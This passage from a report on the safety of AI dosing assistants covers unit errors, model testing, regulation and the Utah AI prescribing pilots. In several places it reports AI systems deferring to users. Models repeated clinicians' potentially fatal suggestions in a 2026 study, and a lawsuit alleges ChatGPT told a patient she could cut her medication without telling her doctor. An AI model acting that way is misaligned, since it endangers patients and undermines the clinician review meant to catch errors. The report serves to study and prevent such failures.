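| A space after the drug's name | Reading "propranolol10mg" as 110 mg | "propranolol 10 mg" |

Many American parents know their child's weight only in pounds, so an assistant can't insist on kilograms. It can ask for the unit, have software convert the weight, and show the result for the parent to confirm. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that weight also affects estimates of kidney function and doses based on body surface area, so a wrong weight can distort a dose in more than one way.

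The rule about needless decimals is useful for the 14 kg child. The exact dose of paracetamol syrup is 8.75 mL, which a parent who overlooks the decimal point would read as 875. Healthify's dose of 8 mL avoids this error. It contains 192 mg, about 9% less than the 210 mg the doctor calculated, and the difference hardly matters for a fever. Rounding to a whole number isn't always safe, because a newborn's entire dose may be less than 1 mL.

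The evidence suggests that parents measure doses more accurately when they use only millilitres. In the 2014 study, 27.6% of parents who used only millilitres mismeasured the dose they intended, compared with 42.5% of those who used teaspoons or tablespoons. These groups may have differed in other ways, but in the randomised experiment, too, the most accurate parents were those whose label and measuring tool both used only millilitres. Some people have still resisted using millilitres alone. In an interview with NICHD, the US child health institute, Yin described a fear that parents who are used to teaspoons would find millilitres confusing.

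Household spoons are a poor substitute for an oral syringe, and *Quantifying household liquid medicine dosing errors in Sri Lanka* found that even measuring cups and commercially made graduated spoons were substantially inaccurate. An assistant should therefore tell the parent to use an oral syringe marked in millilitres, and should not assume they have one at home.

"Eighteen" and "eighty" sound alike, so Patient Safety Solutions suggests that staff who repeat a spoken order say the digits separately, as in "one eight". A voice assistant should say doses the same way and also show them on a screen if there is one.

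All these rules depend on someone reading the answer carefully. Kurttila and colleagues asked a panel of five experts to propose safeguards for potassium, then ordered the proposals using a ranking from ISMP. Measures that make an error impossible, such as ready-mixed potassium solutions and oral syringes that don't fit a drip, rank highest. Technology such as bar codes, prescribing software and smart pumps comes next, followed by standard procedures and checklists. Training and reminders rank lowest. The World Health Organization likewise recommends that ordinary wards use ready-to-use potassium solutions instead of concentrates that staff have to dilute.

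An assistant's warning to "double-check this dose" is a reminder, so it belongs at the bottom of that ranking. For potassium, an assistant could do more good by naming the ready-mixed bag the hospital stocks than by explaining how to dilute a concentrate. If the hospital doesn't stock one, the assistant should direct the nurse to the pharmacy.

### When a clinician and a model share an error

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate assistant. Suppose an assistant gets 50 doses in 1,000 wrong, and a pharmacist recalculates every dose but misses 10% of the errors. Five wrong doses get through. A newer assistant gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, but the pharmacist comes to trust it and recalculates only one dose in ten. About nine wrong doses now get through.

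These numbers are invented, and the studies of pharmacists working with AI have had mixed results. In the test by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists were less accurate on dosing errors with a model's help than without it. Automation bias could explain this, though the study didn't establish the cause. But the junior pharmacists whose model was connected to drug leaflets missed far fewer faulty prescriptions with its help. The danger of relying on a tool depends on how often it is wrong and whether the user can tell.

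The person can also influence the AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published diagnostic cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

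When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it. Some of that gain came from copying the clinician. When the clinician had missed the diagnosis, the models did 5.4 points worse than on their own. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting was essentially unaffected.

The misleading lists also contained harmful suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that experts judged potentially fatal, GPT-5 at high reasoning repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning repeated 11.1%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the average repetition rate for these suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure restored much of their lost accuracy.

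The study was about diagnosis and tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so its percentages don't carry over to dosing, though the mechanism probably does. A nurse might ask, "He's 31 kg, so I make it 465 mg of paracetamol. Is that right?" The question supplies both the wrong weight and a dose to agree with. If the assistant agrees, the nurse will feel surer of the answer, and a colleague may later see two matching opinions that come from the same mistake. The harm can compound this way even if the nurse and the assistant are each quite accurate alone.

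Hospitals can prevent some of this by putting the steps in the right order. The nurse should ask for a dose without suggesting one, and the assistant should take the weight from the original record. Some drugs, such as insulin, potassium and opioids, are called high-alert medications because an error with them is especially likely to cause serious harm. For these, a pharmacist should enter a dose before seeing the assistant's. Software can then compare the two and hold the order if they differ. This takes several minutes each time, so a hospital can't do it for every dose.

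At home there is usually no pharmacist, and a parent who has just asked for a dose is unlikely to be able to recalculate it. But the parent can see things that the assistant can't, such as the strength printed on the bottle, the unit on the bathroom scale and the level of liquid in the syringe. The assistant should ask about each of these separately, without suggesting the answer, so that the parent's reply is an independent check. For example, it should ask "What strength is printed on the label?" rather than "Is it the 120 mg in 5 mL bottle?", which primes the parent to say yes.

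## Testing an assistant before release

Whether an assistant asks "What strength is printed on the label?" depends on its instructions and its screen as well as on the language model inside it. A hospital or developer therefore has to test the finished product. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. Define which questions the assistant may answer.
2. List the ways an answer can fail and how serious each failure would be.
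3. Build test cases around those failures.
4. Set the pass marks before running the test.
5. Run the cases through the whole product, then watch people use it.
6. Repeat the test after every change.

The task being tested should be narrow, such as advising parents on single doses of two named paracetamol syrups for children aged one to eleven, because "medication questions" is too broad to test. The assistant should pass everything else, such as a suspected overdose or a child with liver disease, to a pharmacist or an emergency service, and some test cases should check that it does.

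Tests need to score refusals too, because withholding advice can cause harm. Wu and colleagues found that taking no action in their medical consultations could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, while the models they tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6%. Dosing questions may be less urgent than those consultations, but a test that gives full marks for every refusal would favour an assistant that refuses too often to be useful.

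### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way of finding weak points in a process before anyone gets hurt. A team goes through the process step by step and lists what could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure, often from 1 to 10, on how often it is likely to occur, how severe it would be and how easily it would go unnoticed, and multiplies the three scores.

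*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives scales for medical AI. Occurrence runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, and the chance of missing the failure runs from below 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 5. With invented scores, part of the analysis for the paracetamol assistant might look like this:

| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Hard to notice | Product |
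|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the weaker bottle | 6 | 6 | 9 | 324 |
| Takes 31 lb for 31 kg | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 |
| Gives a volume the syringe can't measure | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Gives ten times the dose | 2 | 10 | 3 | 60 |

Ranking failures by the product of their scores puts an awkward volume above a tenfold overdose. A team should therefore prioritize any failure with a very high severity score, whatever its product.

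The list also depends on who writes it. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists analyse how the same Sri Lankan hospital dispensed medicines. One team listed 48 failures and the other 42. For the step where the pharmacist hands over and explains the medicine, the first team found 14 and the second six. Two teams working separately will probably produce a better list than one, especially if one of them includes nurses or parents.

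Few published studies apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to language models, and most of those concern documents rather than doses. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) presents a list of 14 failure modes for hospital discharge summaries, which was tried on 36 summaries from four patients. Reviewers agreed fairly well on which failures were present and how severe they were. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes a system that explains heart scans to patients. Its developers listed three possible failures in advance, including misread numbers and invented clinical implications. Listing these failures did not prevent them all, as one report wrongly inferred that the patient had been treated with a pacemaker.

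Normand and colleagues' study was closer to dosing, though it analysed failures after they occurred. They found 178 failures in their model's medication reviews of 148 patients. A clinician graded each failure by the harm it would probably cause if someone followed the advice without further review. A release test needs the same kind of grading because there are no injured patients to count. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) mentions Dean and Barber's older scale for scoring medication errors whose outcome is unknown.

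### Building the cases

Every failure on the list needs test cases that would expose it. *MedPhysBench* builds cases around named errors, such as leaving a time unit unconverted or swapping two digits. A tester can calculate in advance the wrong answer each error would produce. If the assistant answers 465 mg for the 14 kg child, it has probably treated the child's weight in pounds as kilograms.

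Each case should come in several versions that differ in one respect.

| What to vary | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 14 kg, 14,000 g, 31 lb | The same dose after rounding |
| Spelling of a quantity | 0.5 g, 500 mg, "half a gram" | The same answer |
| Missing data | No weight, or no time for the last dose | A question, unless the answer is no either way |
| Drug name | Trazodone and tramadol, Celexa and Celebrex | The right drug's rule, or a question if the spelling is unclear |
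| Weight | 2.4 kg, 24 kg, 240 kg | The right rule and maximum, or a query if the weight doesn't fit the age |
| Language | "0.5 mg" in English, "0,5 mg" in German | The same dose |
| Repetition | The same question ten times | An acceptable dose every time |

Pharmacy Times lists the drug names as easily confused pairs, such as trazodone, an antidepressant, and tramadol, an opioid. Languages need special care because a German writer may use "1.000 mg" to mean a thousand milligrams, which an English reader would take to mean one milligram.

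An assistant should pass a set of question versions only if it answers every one correctly. Atta-Duncan also used this strict standard. Testers need to repeat the runs even with random sampling turned off, because the answers can still vary.

Testers should permanently keep every case that has produced a serious error. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that the 15 worst questions each caused high-risk errors in more than half of 34 models, and a small random sample could easily miss such questions. Testers should also hold some cases back from the developers, who might otherwise tune the assistant to the test. Pharmacists should work out the reference answers independently, since published answer keys have contained many mistakes.

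### Testing the grader

An automatic grader can also miss some kinds of error. To measure this, Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with correct records of AI agents ordering drugs and tests in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri copied each record and inserted one fault, such as a dose multiplied by ten or a deleted laboratory check, to make 416 faulty records.

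The test's original grader caught every wrong dose, but it accepted all 38 records with a missing laboratory check. Six language models also judged the records. When given only the final answer, they couldn't detect faults that didn't change it, and they flagged about half of the correct records. They did much better with the full record, although MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. A majority vote of the six models caught 87% of the faults, and adding a rule-based checker raised that to 97%.

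Ghafouri also made edits that were meant to be harmless, to see whether the judges would raise false alarms, which is a good idea for any dosing test. One of them added a zero after the decimal point of a number, which isn't harmless in a written dose because a reader may overlook the decimal point.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong pass mark

Two of the models that Kousar and colleagues tested on DoseBench were about equally accurate, but one approved more than three times as many forbidden doses as the other. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference because rejecting a safe dose lowers it as much as approving a dangerous one.

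One misplaced character in a dose can be the worst possible error, but training may not teach a model to treat it as more serious than other small errors in text. Bayati, whose team built a model that rewrites prescription instructions for patients, told Stanford University (2025) that models "aren't penalized much during their training for small errors" in text.

Pass marks should therefore depend on the severity of the error. The severity levels below are Ghafouri's, adapted from a US index of medication errors. The examples and pass marks are illustrations, and each hospital's pharmacists should set the actual pass marks.

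| Level | Possible result | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No plausible effect | 8.8 mL instead of 8.75 mL | None |
| 1 | No harm, or extra monitoring | One paracetamol dose 30% too high | At most 2% of cases |
| 2 | Temporary harm that needs treatment | Two extra units of insulin for a child whose glucose falls by 60 mg/dL per unit | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Permanent harm, life support or death | Ten times the dose of morphine | No errors, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 |

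The level depends on the size of the error, its direction and the drug. Ghafouri's rules put a tenfold overdose of potassium or magnesium at level 3 and a tenfold underdose at level 2. Rating underdoses lower seems reasonable for many patients, but someone with ketoacidosis can die if given a tenth of the insulin they need. No clinician had reviewed Ghafouri's levels, and a hospital should have its specialists set the levels for each drug.

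Points are useful for comparing two versions of an assistant. Suppose a version loses 1 point for each level 1 error, 10 for each level 2 error and 100 for each level 3 error, and two versions each get 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A version whose errors are all at level 1 loses 20 points, while one with four errors at level 3 and the rest at level 1 loses 416.

The most serious errors need their own limit, though, and a points total shouldn't decide the release, because good results elsewhere can hide a dangerous failure. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of advice on cancer treatment, uses a weighted score in which wrongly approving an unsupported therapy counts most, at 30%. A system could approve one unsupported therapy in ten and still score 97 out of 100 if it did everything else perfectly.

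### How many cases are enough

If an assistant gets a share *p* of answers wrong, its chance of answering *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

A perfect score on 300 cases therefore still allows a true error rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a shortcut: after *n* cases without an event, the upper limit is 3 ÷ *n*. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the assistant needs about 30,000 cases without an error:

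3 ÷ 30,000 = 0.0001

One error raises the number of cases required to about 47,500. Good assistants will often fail too. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error.

The cases also have to be independent and resemble the questions that users will ask. Asking 100 questions 300 times each produces 30,000 answers but doesn't show how the assistant handles other questions. The limit applies to each drug separately. If only 30 of 300 cases concern insulin and the assistant gets all 30 right, its error rate for insulin could still be about 10%.

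These numbers look excessive until the assistant has many users. Suppose it gives 100,000 answers a day, 1% of them wrong, and later checks catch 90% of the errors:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 100

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, 1% of them are wrong, and checks catch 90% of the errors. A hundred wrong answers a day would still get through, and more would if the checks tend to miss the kinds of errors the assistant makes. If the checks also flag 5% of the 99,000 correct answers, staff would have to review 4,950 false alarms a day as well as 900 real errors. With the same checks, the assistant's error rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 for only one error a day to get through.

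An error rate of 1% is plausible. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of a working system, experts judged 1.1% of 1,000 outputs unsafe and inappropriate, and another 3.1% somewhat so. Those outputs all came with red alerts and covered general care, so the figure is only a rough guide to the error rate for dosing advice.

### Testing the whole product

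A model's score can't vouch for the product built around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the argument with two imaginary clinical assistants that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. They behave differently, but a test of the model alone would give both the same score. In symbols:

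B = f(M, S, C)

An assistant's behaviour depends on its model, on the prompt, tools, memory and interface around the model, and on its users and setting. Testing the model alone predicts the assistant's behaviour only if the other factors are fixed or don't matter.

One experiment gave three models 15 prompts under four sets of instructions. Raters scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer. Instructions to provide this help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. Each average comes from only 12 replies, and the scores don't measure whether the answers were right. DoseBench provides stronger evidence for dosing, since adding a one-sentence checklist to the prompt stopped GPT-5.4-mini from approving forbidden doses.

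Tests of the model alone are cheaper and their results are easier to compare, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital can use these tests to choose which models to try, then test the product with its real prompt, calculator, drug database and screen.

Testing also has to include people using the product. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Simulated users, played by another model, did better than real users and predicted their results poorly. The study was about diagnosis and used older models, but a dosing assistant could fail in the same way. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) treats how a dose is written as a separate risk,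 because the format affects how often carers mismeasure the dose. Testers should give parents a bottle and a syringe and measure what they draw up.

### When to use a fixed calculator

A dose question should go to a fixed calculator if someone can write down the complete rule in advance and a large error could seriously harm the patient. Weight-based doses and pump rates usually qualify. A calculator is also much easier to test. If a syrup calculator accepts weights from 5 to 50 kg in steps of 0.1 kg and two strengths, it has 902 possible inputs. A tester can check them all, so no statistical estimate is necessary.

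The assistant can still collect the inputs, show them to the user for confirmation and explain the result. Fixed programs, like the one tested on DoseBench, handle ordinary language badly, so the assistant is needed for these steps. If choosing the dose takes judgement, as with potassium for a patient whose kidneys are failing, the question should go to a pharmacist. The language model can answer alone on questions that don't involve working out a dose, such as whether to take a tablet with food.

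### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a main claim divided into smaller ones, evidence, and arguments that connect them. The paper also notes that the FDA encourages safety cases for medical devices. According to *Trusta* (2023), the aim is acceptable safety in a stated setting, because absolute safety is unachievable.

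For the paracetamol assistant, the main claim might be that parents can safely use it for the two named syrups. Three smaller claims could support it:

- No single dose exceeds 20 mg/kg. The evidence is a limit in separate software and a test of every permitted input.
- The assistant asks for the weight or strength if it is missing. The evidence is 3,000 varied cases without a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000.
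- Parents draw up the dose they read. The evidence is a trial with real syringes.

The 20 mg/kg limit protects a child only if the child's weight is correct. Writing out the argument shows that it therefore needs a fourth claim, that the assistant does not confuse pounds with kilograms.

No one seems to have published a safety case for a language model that gives doses. The nearest example is *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). It covers the AI Clinician, which isn't a language model but suggests doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The team defined four hazards, such as giving the maximum dose of a blood-pressure-raising drug to someone whose pressure is already high. In 984,269 past treatment decisions, clinicians made one of these hazardous choices 21,489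 times. The original AI would have made one 20,079 times, and a version retrained with penalties for these choices would have done so 18,929 times.

The retrained version was safer by this measure, but it still chose a hazardous option in 1.9% of decisions. A fixed limit outside the model could have blocked all of those choices. The team had reason to hesitate over such a limit, because doctors don't agree on exact thresholds for blood pressure and may knowingly tolerate low pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well. There is no such doubt about a tenfold overdose of paracetamol, so the limit there should be absolute.

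A safety case covers only the version that the hospital tested. A new model, an edited prompt or an updated drug database requires another round of testing, starting with the cases that caused serious errors before. Compressing a model can also change its accuracy. On Atta-Duncan's questions with powers of ten, the less compressed copy of one Qwen model scored 88.6% and the more compressed copy scored 90.2%. If the pharmacy starts stocking a different strength of syrup, the hospital has to repeat the test even though the software is the same.

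## Supervising an assistant in use

Even a well-tested assistant can start making errors after release, because drugs, users and software keep changing. The law partly determines who has to watch for these errors, and it treats a hospital's dosing tool differently from a general chatbot that answers the same question.

### When dosing software is a medical device

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026, in guidance that replaces the 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

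1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient data or trusted references.
3. It supports a health professional's decision but doesn't make it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition matters most for a dose. Its wording appears in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026). A tool that shows a nurse 14 × 15 ÷ 24 = 8.75 mL, with the source of each number, probably meets the condition, but one that shows only "8.75 mL" probably doesn't.

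Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that language models fail this condition because nobody can inspect the probabilities behind an answer, a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, and its citations may be invented or irrelevant. The first two objections are weaker for a dose calculation, because a nurse can check 14 × 15 ÷ 24 without knowing how the model produced it. The third still applies, since a false source for the 15 mg/kg rule would make a wrong dose look well supported.

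The exemption covers only tools for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, calls decision support for these users "generally device territory". An app that tells parents how much paracetamol to give is therefore probably a device.

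General chatbots are harder to classify because US law defines a medical device by its intended use, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals. The new guidance doesn't settle the question because, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, it never specifically mentions AI. A parent could get the same "8.75 mL" from a regulated app or from a chatbot that no regulator has examined for dosing. The chatbot isn't safer than the app. In the insulin study by Healey and colleagues, ChatGPT rarely warned parents about earlier doses.

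The EU also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, as a tenfold dose of morphine could, the software is in class III, the highest.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for medical use. According to Xu, these duties include technical documentation and collecting performance data after release. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is meant for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

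In Britain, the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) gives dose calculation as an example of decision support that usually counts as a medical device. Classification depends on intended purpose there too, so general chatbots mostly fall outside device regulation. DTN-UK has warned that these chatbots cannot safely recommend insulin doses, but its advice doesn't bind the companies that run them.

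### Utah's staged pilots

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI prescribe, and is doing so in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

The first company was Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photo of the label or bottle, and looks up the prescription in a pharmacy database. If the database shows a newer dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.

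Nolla Health's system, announced on 5 October 2026, writes new prescriptions, but only for topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

In both pilots, doctors check the system less as it proves reliable. The figures for Nolla come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

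| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors each |
| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month, plus every referral or side effect |

To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If the pilot began on the day of the announcement, it can't reach the third stage before 28 December 2026.

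The state has since tightened the rule for Doctronic. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before it can leave the first stage, whereas the old rule required 250 patients in total. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals mostly for cholesterol tablets would provide little evidence about how Doctronic handles blood thinners.

### Do the limits match the errors?

Both pilots avoid nearly all the arithmetic in a dose calculation. Doctronic copies a dose a doctor has already chosen, and acne cream is not dosed by body weight. Doctronic's list of 192 medicines also leaves out high-alert medications such as insulin, opioids and potassium. Its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company excluded all injectable drugs for safety (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). These limits fit the evidence on errors well.

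A copied dose can still become wrong when the patient changes. The list includes apixaban, an anticoagulant. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, and its prescribing information recommends 2.5 mg if at least two of these are true:

- The patient is 80 or older.
- The patient weighs 60 kg or less.
- The patient's creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL or more.

For example, a 79-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg and has a normal creatinine might take 5 mg of apixaban twice a day. When she turns 80, she meets two of the criteria for a lower dose, and renewing her old prescription would give her double the recommended amount. The system isn't allowed to halve the dose, so it has to detect the problem and refer her to a doctor. The agreement requires it to ask about new symptoms, other medicines and recent laboratory tests, but doesn't list weight among the checks. A fixed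 rule that asks for age, weight and creatinine at every apixaban renewal would close this gap.

Other drugs on the list raise similar doubts. Glipizide, for diabetes, can push blood sugar too low, and doctors adjust levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, according to blood tests. Their inclusion doesn't fit the report in Medical Economics (2026) that the pilot excludes higher-risk medicines and those that need regular laboratory monitoring. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examined whether the system should need access to the patient's health record, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, includes better use of such records among the pilot's improvements. For a patient like the woman on apixaban,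 the record would probably show her latest weight and creatinine.

### What the first results show

Utah published five months of Doctronic results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

- The system recommended 720 renewals. The first reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 and wanted more information for the other 65.
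- A second doctor looked at those 65. For about 22, neither doctor found the renewal appropriate on the information that the system had gathered.
- The system referred 280 requests, and doctors judged about 87 of these referrals too cautious.

The 97% agreement rate after the second review is generous. The second doctor saw only the renewals the first had questioned, so the review could raise the rate but not lower it. The first doctor's 91% is a fairer comparison with Nolla's 95% target, and it falls short. The Doctronic agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no figure.

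The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the system's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it, though the state has started an independent review. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. According to the report, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

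Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctors were still approving every renewal when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot seven months after its launch. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal often calls for judgement about side effects, overdue tests and new medicines. The American College of Physicians adds in its *Joint letter to chair of Utah MLB regarding use of AI* that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently.

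The College is right, and the size of the stages is one reason. By the 3 ÷ *n* shortcut, 100 patients without a serious event still allow a true rate of up to 3%, and 500 allow 0.6%. Monthly samples are also slow to find rare errors. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error a month and doctors review a random 10% of its prescriptions. The chance that they miss every such error for a year is:

0.9¹² = 28%

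Sampling works better if it isn't purely random. Reviewers could check every renewal of an anticoagulant and a small share of the antihistamines.

How quickly a referred patient reaches a doctor also matters. Legion Health runs a third Utah pilot, for psychiatric medicines. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Legion has to refer patients who show signs of suicidal thinking, and urgent reviews should reach a doctor's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean three working days.

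### Lawsuits over chatbot advice

The most serious allegations concern general chatbots, not supervised pilots. Three lawsuits from 2026 accuse OpenAI of harming people through ChatGPT's medical advice, but their claims about what caused the harm are unproven.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with epilepsy, died of a seizure. Her family sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her to reduce her epilepsy medicine (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). In one reported exchange, about an antidepressant, she asked whether she could cut her pills without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT answered "yes, you can absolutely do that".

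If the account is accurate, the advice itself was wrong, and calculating half a tablet correctly wouldn't have helped. Whether the advice caused Wan's death is a separate question. Stopping or reducing epilepsy medicine can bring on seizures, but she had been having them almost daily since about 2021, when her medicine began to work less well.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his claim that it helped him choose medicines and gave him dosage instructions. A miscalculated dose could be part of this case, but nobody has established that.

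In the third case, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. This case does not involve a dose.

None of this shows that chatbots' arithmetic errors are harmless. A family can find months of bad advice in a chat history, but may mistake the effects of a single misplaced decimal point for the illness getting worse. Some published examples of AI dosing errors are also invented. To illustrate a legal argument, Xu made up a case in which an adult-style dose of the antibiotic gentamicin harms a baby.

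### Keeping a record

If a 14 kg child gets 465 mg of paracetamol by mistake, someone has to find out why before it happens to another child. A log can show which step went wrong.

| What to record | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The user's exact words and any photo | The parent typed "31" without a unit |
| The values the assistant extracted, with units | It stored 31 lb as 31 kg |
| The dosing rule and its source | It used a daily amount as a single dose |
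| Every tool call and its result | It skipped the calculator or sent it the wrong strength |
| The reply as the user saw it | It turned 8.75 mL into 8.75 mg |
| The versions of the model, prompt and drug database | An update introduced the fault |
| Any change a nurse or pharmacist made | A person caught the error |

The Doctronic agreement requires a log of every decision point. Xu proposes also securing such records cryptographically, so that nobody can alter them undetected after an injury. These logs hold sensitive health data, so a hospital also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

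The last row of the table covers near-miss reports, which usually outnumber injuries. Every dose that an automatic limit blocks and every answer that a pharmacist corrects is a near miss. Several nurses questioned Felicity's overdose of dalteparin before one of them found the mistake. If they had all reported their doubts to one person, three queries about the same drug might have prompted a recalculation sooner. Staff need a quick way to report, such as a button beside the answer, and shouldn't have to prove that the dose was wrong.

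Companies also need a reason to report honestly. Utah treats a referral to a doctor as the system working correctly, so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients.

### When to stop, and who decides

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies running new-prescription pilots, such as Nolla, to report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report pauses independent prescribing, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end any agreement at any time.

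A dosing assistant needs earlier triggers, because a severe adverse event means that a patient has already come to harm. A hospital could suspend it after any of these:

- One tenfold error reaches a user, whether or not anyone gives the dose.
- The share of answers that the dose limits block doubles in a week.
- The log shows answers to dose questions without a calculator call.
- The supplier changes the model without notice.

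Suspension shouldn't leave staff with nothing. The hospital's fixed calculators and dosing tables have to keep working when the assistant is off.

Someone must also have the authority to switch the assistant off. In the Utah pilots, every prescription carries the name and licence of a human doctor, but that alone may not ensure much accountability. In the Doctronic agreement as signed, the state's licensing division promised not to pursue doctors for unprofessional conduct if they merely acted as the named prescriber, relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient, though a patient could still sue. In a hospital, the responsible person should be someone who reads the logs, such as a senior pharmacist with time set aside for it, and who can stop the assistant without asking the department that bought it.

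### Why the real error rate is hard to know

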